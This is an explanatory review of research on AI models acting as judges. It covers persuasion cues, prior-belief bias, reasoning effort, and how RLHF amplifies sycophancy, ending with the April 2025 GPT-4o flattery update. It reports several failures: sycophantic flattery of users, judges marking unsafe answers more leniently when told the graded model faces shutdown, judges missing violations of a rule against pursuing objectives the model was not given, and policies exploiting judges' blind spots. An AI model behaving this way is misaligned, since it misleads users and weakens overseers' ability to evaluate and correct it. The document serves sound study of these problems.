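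GPT-4o followed the precedent and the experienced judges followed the defendant's character, so the model responded to argument and the judges to a cue, if those labels are right. Both are open to question. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could take remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. A precedent also carries the issuing court's authority as well as its reasoning, and changing the precedent changes both. A model that simply copied the earlier court's decision would produce much the same results as one that responded to the court's reasoning.

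Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the federal judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but it stopped responding to the precedent. It often mentioned the defendant's good conduct after the war but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to apply legal realism, the view that judges consider more than formal rules, it gave policy reasons for the same verdict as before.

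The GPT-4o result comes from a working paper that Posner and Saran first posted in January 2025, and the published version adds newer models. Of 14 further runs, counting different temperature settings (which control randomness) separately, 12 were closer to the students than to the federal judges. But a model could be closer to the students and still differ widely from them. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for GPT-4o.

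The newer models also varied in their response to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, GPT-4.1 did so at one of the two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that the newer models responded to details missing from the summaries given to GPT-4o. This is doubtful, because GPT-4o received summaries of only the precedent and the trial judgment. The sympathetic details were in the facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full.

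In a later experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a road accident case and varied the law, the location and how sympathetic the parties were. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls the AI models formalist, meaning they apply legal rules strictly. He and Saran do not conclude that this makes the models better judges, because the students were formalist too and few people would appoint students as judges.

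### Judges told to ignore their own beliefs

A judge may also have an opinion on the question before it reads any argument, a problem that complicates research on people too. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, point out that computational studies had attributed persuasion to debaters' language, while psychologists had pointed to readers' prior beliefs.

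Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tried to keep such beliefs out. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one passage for each side and told it to answer yes or no using only the supplied text. A passage's win rate was how often the model gave that passage's answer. They then edited passages and measured the change in win rate.

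Adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a sentence at the top that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. It is sensible to look for relevance, but this sentence provides no evidence for either answer, so it worked as a cue. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old, but one result still matters for later work because it shows that a judge's ratings of arguments and its verdicts can depend on different things. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages changed the models' answers.

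It is also uncertain whether a judge can disregard its beliefs when told to. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which include misinformation, harmful stereotypes and matters of opinion. Fifteen models rated how persuasive each argument was from 1 to 7, and one of the prompts told them to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

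In the most striking cases, a model gave a 6 or 7 to a bare assertion it agreed with and a 1 or 2 to a well-made argument for the opposite view. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, and the model praised the sentence's reliance on evidence, although it contained none. Human raters gave both versions 1.

The average differences are smaller but still large. For harmful claims, adding a negation raised the score by 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B, 1.6 with GPT-4o mini and 2.5 with DeepSeek v3.2. None of the four prompts removed the effect for harmful claims or misinformation, and telling models to set their opinions aside increased it in 35% to 43% of conditions. Most of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards, but DeepSeek's result suggests that size alone doesn't remove the effect.

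The judges may only have been recognising the truth. To test preferences where that explanation is weaker, Zahraei and colleagues built RevealQA, a set of 2,947 *minimal pairs*, which are sentences that differ only in the group they mention. GPT-4o mini refused to say whether atheists or Jews were more moral, but it rated the persuasiveness of "Atheists are moral" at 5 and "Jews are moral" at 2. Gemma 2 9B gave 7 to a sentence saying that Black people should be allowed to own property and 1 to the same sentence about white people. Neither sentence contains an argument, and no fact about property rights could justify the difference.

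To test whether a model's beliefs affect its persuasiveness ratings, Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, while its ratings of strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. These are the extreme examples, and the average changes were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The training was heavy, with up to 500 passes over the documents. The beliefs must have caused the change, because there is no truth about Anvik for the model to recognise, and a general shift in its scores would not have reversed with the documents.

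Zahraei and colleagues compared three training stages of Tulu 3, whose developers published its intermediate versions, to see where ordinary training introduces the effect. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third rewards answers that a program can check. For misinformation, the average gap between the negated and original claims was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second and 3.14 after the third.

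Preference training therefore increased the gap by about a third, but most of the gap existed before that stage. Zahraei and colleagues attribute it more to the training data than to the method, and they found that two safety datasets treat demographic groups very unevenly. Testing a single sequence of stages can't show which matters more, because the data and the method changed together.

### Cue, bias or something else

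A judge's prior belief doesn't fit neatly into either route to persuasion. Unlike a heading or a confident tone, it comes from the judge rather than the answer. It can also be relevant, since knowing that bleach does not cure COVID-19 is a good reason to prefer the answer that says so.

In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, beliefs can bias how people weigh arguments, making them look harder for faults in arguments they dislike. AI judges may have the same bias, but it can't explain high scores for bare assertions, which contain no argument to weigh.

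Bayes' rule suggests another explanation. It describes how evidence should change the odds that a claim is true:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the argument

An argument of strength 10 multiplies the odds of its claim by 10, while a bare assertion has a strength of 1 and leaves them unchanged. Suppose a judge puts the odds that bleach does not cure COVID-19 at 99:1. After reading a bare assertion that bleach does not work, the judge should still consider that claim 99% likely. If it then reads an argument of strength 10 that bleach is a cure, the odds of a cure should rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. A judge that reported these probabilities as ratings would score the empty assertion far above the good argument, even though it had weighed both correctly. It should instead rate the arguments by their strengths, 1 and 10.

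The ConvinceQA scores look more like the probabilities than the strengths. The judges were asked how well someone had argued for the conclusion, but they seem to have scored whether it was true. Their written explanations support this. Among the bare assertions that scored 5 or more, the explanation acknowledged the lack of evidence in 88% of cases and justified the high score anyway, often by calling the claim generally accepted. Such explanations may not reveal what produced a score, but they show that the judges could detect the missing argument.

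Prior belief is probably a third influence on a judge, alongside cues and arguments. It can lead the judge to answer a different question from the one it was asked, and it may also bias how the judge weighs arguments. These two effects are hard to tell apart when scores are near 1 or 7, because a strong argument then has little room to raise or lower them. A better test would use claims about which the judge is nearly undecided and compare strong with weak arguments on both sides. Argument strength should matter about equally on each side if the judge only answers a different question, but less on the side it disfavours if it also weighs arguments unfairly.

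People can sometimes admit that an argument is strong without being persuaded by it, as the students did in Liberman's experiment on essay exams.

Judging the conclusion instead of the argument may do more good than harm when a model scores factual answers in training, because developers usually want true conclusions. It does harm when the task is to assess the reasoning. Zahraei and colleagues gave models well-written essays with the same structure and opposite conclusions, and GPT-4o mini scored the ones with harmful conclusions 2.8 points lower. Asking for explicit reasons didn't reliably help, and in a similar test with debate speeches, it raised OLMo 3's preference for the true side from 0.4 points to 2.9.

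Relying on its own beliefs also does harm when a judge should rely on a supplied document. In Zahraei and colleagues' fact-checking test on misinformation, Gemma 2 9B disregarded documents that contradicted its beliefs in 90% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 39% and OLMo 3 in 19%. These documents supported false claims, so ignoring them would often be wise outside the test, but the same habit would stop a judge from accepting a correct document that is newer than its training data. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges' own knowledge can override the reference answer they are supposed to grade against, and that common changes to the prompt don't prevent this.

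An expectation in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that could inspect a database after another AI system had moved it. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and one scored the work 0.99. The other had read a false warning from a supposed expert. It deferred to the expert and failed the work with a score of 0.70, even though it had already checked the evidence it needed. The example shows only that this can happen.

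## Giving AI judges more thought, more knowledge or more distraction

Researchers can change a language model's prompt or settings to roughly reproduce most of the conditions that persuasion studies vary in people.

| Condition in people | Nearest change to a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Time to think | A higher limit on reasoning | The model may not use it, or may use it to defend its first answer |
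| Knowledge | A reference answer or source text | The judge can compare wording without following the argument |
| Distraction | Irrelevant material or a second task | A distracted listener misses part of the message, but the model still has all of it |
| Personal relevance | A sentence about what depends on the verdict | The model has nothing to gain or lose, and the sentence may hint at a verdict |
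| Accountability | A required justification or a second reviewer | The judge never has to face anyone, and may have no information that a reviewer exists |

The match is probably weakest for relevance. Students who learned that they might have to take an exam had a reason to listen. Telling a model about the stakes gives it more information, but doesn't necessarily make it examine the arguments more closely.

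### More reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the most favourable result for longer thought. It compared judges with their thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, they were more accurate and kept their verdicts more often when the prompt contained a biasing cue (91–94% of the time, up from 83–91%). These figures exclude verbosity bias, so they don't show whether thinking reduces judges' preference for longer answers.

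In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) falsely told AI judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. On one set of preference pairs, this lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 73% to 37%. They conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than other models on preference data, though they do better on factual questions.

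Their results are more favorable to reasoning than this conclusion suggests if each reasoning model is compared with its closest relative. With the false majority, DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 20.5 points over four preference datasets, against 32.5 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. A reasoning model built on Llama 3.3 lost 28 points, against 36.5 for Llama 3.3 itself. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason explicitly, lost only 7, so the choice of model mattered more than reasoning did. False appeals to authority on factual questions had mixed effects. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much as its relative (11 points against 22), while the reasoning version of Llama lost more than the original (20 against 14).

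Wang and colleagues also found that placing a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made reasoning models favour the later one, so words that only look like reasoning can influence their judgments.

Models differ in more than how much they think, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied the reasoning limit within each model, from zero to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The models made management decisions rather than judging answers, in thirty scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more.

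However, the amount the models reasoned mostly didn't match the limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 even when the limit was zero. The experiment therefore can't show what effect 8,000 tokens of reasoning would have. Researchers need to measure how much a model reasons instead of relying on the setting.

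Other tests of reasoning effort also gave conflicting results. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a higher effort setting made Claude Opus 5 reason more often but did not weaken its tendency to choose by position. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, found that higher effort reduced this influence in two tasks. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning correlated with lower bias on eight of nine estimation questions, but the study does not treat this as evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias.

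The test closest to ordinary grading is in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Reducing reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, nor leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were wrong answers marked correct.

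Extra thought could do little to improve the judges' results on this test, since they mainly had to compare two answers. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers also took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct.

Thinking makes more difference when another model is arguing for the wrong answer. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Turning on the second model's thinking mode lowered the persuader's success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also sent its own chain of thought. Adding the chain of thought gave the message more reasoning and more words, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made thinking more useful.

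Zhao and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself mattered by replacing the persuader's chain of thought with other text. Persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time without a chain of thought and 65.8% with one. The rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding of the same length and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated. Most of the benefit of showing a chain of thought therefore didn't depend on the reasoning in it. Content still had some influence, because another model's chain of thought on the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%.

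The content of what a model writes before answering may matter more than its length. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt, anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions, perhaps because copying out a misleading number exposes it. Five questions are too few for a significant result, however (p = .057). In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a similar step made a judge worse at finding errors in answers based on documents. In one version, the share of errors it caught fell from 83% to 65%. The judge may have checked the answers against its own restatement, so any mistakes in the restatement could have misled it.

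### Reference answers and records

A reference gives a judge knowledge it may lack, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that the source text largely determined which errors its judge could find. But the judge may then stop examining anything else.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on spotting out-of-date documents. When the judges were given a record with a gap in it, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. Warning them that the record was incomplete, or giving it less authority, led Gemini and GPT-5.5 to catch most or all of these problems again. Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost, but this was not statistically significant with only 24 pairs of documents.

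The false alarms also returned, at about the same rate as when the judges saw only the texts. The warning seems to have made the judges trust the texts instead of the record, without making them compare the two item by item. Human raters similarly tended to copy the AI fact-checker's verdicts, even when it was wrong.

Instructions, another kind of knowledge, changed how the exam markers graded more than effort did. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Two judges can therefore be equally accurate even if one tends to mark too leniently and the other too harshly.

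### Irrelevant material and long rulesets

Persuasion researchers compare how distraction affects strong and weak arguments, but studies of distraction in language models have mostly measured accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) introduced CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem the same but changes its presentation. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems, chains of events and analogies that follow a hidden rule.

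The condition most like human distraction was a second task, remembering three words, which changed accuracy by +0.2 points on arithmetic, −1.3 on chains of events and −6.5 on analogies. Extra problems in the prompt did the most harm when they conflicted with the real one, for instance by suggesting a different rule for an analogy. The order of the text mattered more. Shuffling the steps of all the problems together cut accuracy on arithmetic from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt still contained everything needed to solve the problem.

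Irrelevant material also hurt performance in a more realistic task, in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched contracts for particular clauses. Adding passages from other contracts lowered their average F1 score from 74.4 to 47.5. The score measures, out of 100, how closely the text they returned matched the right passage.

None of these tasks involved judging, and Gupta and colleagues did not run a matched human study. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that a model has started relying on style instead of arguments, because a distracted judge could get worse at recognising good arguments without becoming more responsive to style.

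CogLoadBench could still help with a later experiment on judges, because it includes a check on whether a distraction has taken effect. This check, the Extraneous Load Score, uses 30 measurements of a model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. On problems the score had not been trained on, it was higher for a badly presented prompt than for a well-presented one between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the type of load. It changed by only about 6% when the problems became harder, even though accuracy fell by 17 points on arithmetic and 57 on analogies. Researchers would probably have to recalibrate the score for judging.

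A judge can also miss a violation when it has many rules to check. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges checked each rule alone and then the whole set. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, so the two methods should agree. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

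The two methods disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules and 40–80% when there were all 57. Some of this increase is expected because each added rule gives the separate checks another chance to flag something. If each check wrongly flagged an acceptable answer 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 57 checks would flag it 68% of the time (1 − 0.98^57).

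Comparing verdicts on the same rule avoids this problem, and it still showed that the judges were more lenient. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards finding fewer violations. Many of the largest changes involved style rules such as "Be warm", but all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a safety rule that forbids an AI system from pursuing objectives it was not given.

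Leniency can be reasonable, because one rule can legitimately affect how a judge reads another. Liao and colleagues give an example on their website in which an AI system urged a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B had only the rule about illegal behaviour, it judged that the system was encouraging such behaviour, but when it had all the rules, it judged that the system was encouraging safe behaviour. The second reading is at least arguable, and easier to defend than the melatonin verdict.

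Structured reasoning did not reliably help. When Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, three judges became more consistent and two became less consistent, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The overall verdicts almost always matched the individual verdicts in the same reply, so the judges had not lost track of their findings. Instead, the presence of the other rules had changed how they judged individual rules. Rewriting the rules reduced the inconsistency, as did training a judge to match the verdicts it gave when judging each rule separately, but a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

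### Stated stakes

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, and added one sentence about consequences to the judges' instructions. Depending on the version, the sentence said that low scores would cause the model that wrote the answers to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently shut down, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users.

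Stating the stakes mostly made the judges more lenient. If it worked like personal relevance, it should have made them better at telling harmful answers from safe ones. The largest change came from a reasoning judge based on DeepSeek-R1 when the sentence mentioned release to millions, which ought to call for more care. The share of subtly harmful answers it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, while the share of good answers it labelled unsafe fell only from 9.4% to 8.1%. The gap therefore shrank from about 24 points to 15.

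The overall pattern is less certain than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They compared 72 combinations of judge, answer type and consequence, and report that 58 showed leniency or no change (p < 0.001). Their test counts "no change" as leniency. It also treats the 72 results as independent, but all three consequences share the same baseline, so one unusually strict baseline run would make all three look lenient.

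A keyword search of the reasoning judge's 4,560 chains of thought found no mention of the consequences, so reading the judge's explanations would not have revealed the effect.

### A second reviewer

People did not judge arguments better when they expected to have to explain themselves. Asking an AI judge for explicit reasons has had mixed results, both in the ruleset experiment and in Soumik's tests of prompts. A second model could correct errors that the first can't, because it may not share the same biases.

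Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue. Another model, the auditor, then read the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The auditor's prompt contained no warning about bias. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the four cues: a false claim about what most people chose and a user's mistaken opinion. Qwen alone got 83.0% with the first cue and 65.5% with the second.

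| Auditor | False majority, alone | False majority, as auditor | User's opinion, alone | User's opinion, as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 88.7 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 62.5 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 88.0 | 71.5 |

When GPT-4o audited Qwen's reasoning, it did better against the false majority than either model did alone. GLM-5 was the best auditor when the user gave an opinion, but it was almost as accurate without Qwen's reasoning, so the audit added very little to using GLM-5 alone.

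Qwen alone got 83% of the false-majority questions right and Kimi alone got 87.5%, but together they got only 40%. Kimi must have replaced Qwen's correct answer with a wrong one on at least 43% of the questions, so it can't just have deferred to Qwen. It may have been too ready to reject Qwen's reasoning, or a technical fault may have spoiled some of the answers. Either way, a model's resistance to a cue was a poor guide to how well it corrected another model.

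Wang and colleagues choose the auditor according to the cue. On held-out questions, this gave 88.4% accuracy over all four cues, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% without an audit. The method requires knowing which cue is in the prompt, and a developer who knew that could often remove the cue instead. On human preference data, GPT-4o's audits raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0% when the user had stated an opinion, but GPT-4o alone reached 58.5%.

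A reviewer is also little help if it makes the same mistakes as the judge it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a decision model called Jev confidently disagreed with the label treated as correct. Three language models judged the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts matched Jev's. Taking the middle of the three verdicts would have recovered the label in only one case. However, when four judges agree on an answer that differs from the label, the label may sometimes be wrong.

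### Why agreement with people is the wrong measure

Developers often test a change to a judge by checking whether its verdicts move closer to human ones. Human verdicts reflect the same cues as the judge's, so closer agreement doesn't show that the judge relies less on those cues.

Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs, the better-argued answer is also more polished, and the raters always choose it. In the other 20, the worse-argued answer is more polished, and the raters choose it 12 times. A judge that always picks the more polished answer agrees with the raters on 92 pairs, while one that always picks the better-argued answer agrees on 88. If more thought turned the first judge into the second, agreement would fall by four points, and a developer would probably conclude that thinking had made the judge worse.

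Fact-based labels avoid the raters' tastes, but they still measure only whether a verdict was right. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's record of past accuracy, and then swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source that now had the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its overall pattern of choices. Yet both models could nearly always identify the more reliable source, and both scored 100% once trusted evidence settled the question.

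A source's record is legitimate evidence, so following it is not a fault, as following polish would be. But the experiment shows that accuracy scores can fail to reveal large changes in what influences a judge. In two other Qwen models, adding a written principle for weighing evidence raised the influence of the records by 39 and 47 points, while accuracy on the settled questions stayed at 100%.

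### The experiment that would settle it

The 1981 exam study answered this question about people by varying arguments, source and involvement independently. An equivalent study of AI judges would use two levels each of argument quality, style and amount of thought, and test all eight combinations. In this invented example, a judge scores answers out of ten.

| | Strong, plain | Strong, polished | Weak, plain | Weak, polished |
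|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little thought | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| More thought | 8 | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

When the judge gives little thought, a strong argument adds 1 point and polish adds 2, so a polished answer with a weak argument scores 7 and a plain answer with a strong argument scores 6. With more thought, a strong argument adds 3 points and polish adds only 0.5, so the polished answer scores 5.5 and the plain one scores 8. The effect of argument grows by 2 points while the effect of polish shrinks by 1.5, which is evidence that the judge has shifted from relying on style toward relying on argument.

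If both effects had doubled instead, the judge might only have been using more of the scale. If the style effect had fallen to 0.5 while the argument effect stayed at 1, thinking would have made the judge less responsive to polish but no better at recognising arguments. The scale's upper limit could also shrink the style effect for strong answers, but in the example the effect shrinks just as much for weak answers, which score well below that limit.

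The experiment would need arguments with flaws that don't depend on readers' opinions, such as an inserted logical error. Each argument should have a polished and a plain version of equal length. The experiment should use claims that the judge doesn't already confidently label true or false, and record how many tokens the judge actually uses for reasoning. It would also need many different arguments, since repeating the same five prompts thousands of times still tests only five arguments. Human raters should score the same arguments, because some polish may make an argument easier to follow.

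No published study appears to have run the full design. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes that future work manipulate central and peripheral processing. Zhang and colleagues crossed a source's record with the quality and independence of its evidence, but not with the amount of thought.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, crossed four levels of authority, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone moved the four models' opinions further. Qi and Lerman did not vary how much the models thought either, and gave them descriptions of the studies rather than data to examine.

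The most important comparison is whether thinking weakens the effect of padding more than the effect of a sound argument. Zhao and colleagues come closest to making it, because they tested both thinking in the model being persuaded and replacing the persuader's reasoning with padding. But on the factual questions their persuaders always argued for wrong answers, so a model that just became harder to persuade when it thought would have looked more careful. A fair test would need persuaders that sometimes argue for the right answer.

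## Training on user approval: chat leaderboards and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A judge's biases matter most when developers train a model on its scores, because training can turn the judge's slight preference into a consistent pattern in the model's answers. Two events in April 2025 suggest that this can happen in widely used products. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned to please a leaderboard's voters ranked much higher there than the version Meta released to the public.

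### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to the last step of RLHF:

π_β(y) = π_0(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z(β)

Here π_0(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and Z(β) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers. This β is one divided by the β in the earlier penalty formula.

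The list in the egg example has a reward advantage of 0.28, so β = 10 gives the 94% worked out earlier if lists are independent of everything else that affects the reward. The table also includes other values of β and a model that rarely writes lists at first.

| β | Lists in half of answers at the start | Lists in 5% of answers at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 7% |
| 5 | 80% | 18% |
| 10 | 94% | 46% |
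| 20 | 99.6% | 93% |

Shapira and colleagues also derive how fast a feature spreads. As β rises, the share of answers with the feature changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the feature and the reward, measured under the policy at that point. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, this is

rate of change = p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

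where p is the current share. At the start of the example, the rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points per unit of β. At 94% it has fallen to about 1.5 points, because few answers without lists remain to lose ground. The factor p × (1 − p) also explains why a model that almost never agrees with a false statement is fairly safe at first, even if its reward model likes agreement.

The formula compares average rewards, so a feature can become more common even if the judge doesn't reward it directly. If a judge rewards thoroughness but neither rewards nor penalizes lists, and thorough answers tend to contain lists, training will produce more lists. An increase in lists after training therefore doesn't prove that the judge was biased towards them.

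Training is certain to shift the model toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward only when β is small. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user gets a reward of 1, while 90% of answers that correct the user get 0 and the other 10% get 3. Agreement then gets a higher average reward (1 against 0.3). A model that starts by agreeing half the time will agree 55% of the time at β = 0.5 but only 15% of the time at β = 2, because a larger β gives much more weight to the few corrections that get 3. A large β can also make flattery more common even when corrections get a higher average reward, if a few flattering answers score very high.

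A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, not the gaps between them. If only lists affected the score and each answer had a 50% chance of containing one, picking the best of four would produce a list 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), whether a list added 0.28 or 0.001 to the score. In practice, other differences between answers often outweigh a small preference for lists, so that preference has less effect.

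### When agreement earns more than correction

Shapira and colleagues applied this reasoning to sycophancy. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in which the user hints at an answer or asks whether the model is sure of its first reply. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to put accuracy first and correct any mistake. Three openly available reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

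The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply. On the remaining prompts, the correcting answers generally earned more.

The 30–40% may not be entirely due to agreement. The instructions to support the user could also have made the answers warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts also contain no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. If the figure includes such prompts, some of the agreement behind it was harmless or correct.

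Next, they split the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, and ran best-of-N sampling on answers from a different model. Picking from more answers made the winner agree with the user more often where agreement had scored higher, and less often where correction had. This is close to what the theory guarantees, since they used the same reward model to split the prompts and pick the answers. But it shows that the preference carried over from answers written under instructions to agree or correct to answers that another model gave without such instructions.

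Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of that model trained further by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effect of everything else the training rewarded.

The preference for agreement can come from the human votes. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. A few strongly rejected answers can outweigh many mildly preferred ones in this average, so it can favour correction even when agreement wins more often. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds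 are −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. A rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and a rater who is the user always shares it. This matters for consumer products because the person who clicks thumbs-up in a chat has nearly always written the question.

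Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. If agreement simply added 0.28 to every reward, λ would be 0.28 and cancel it exactly. The resulting policy is the closest, of all those that meet the condition, to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy already in the starting model.

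The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Praise, silence and selective use of facts can all support a false belief without stating it, and a policy trained with the penalty could learn whichever of these the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty is optimal in their idealised setting but did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

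They also see their results as support for replacing human votes with written rules or AI feedback. This would avoid copying the raters' biases, but the formula applies to any reward. A policy trained on an AI judge can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots instead, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

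OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

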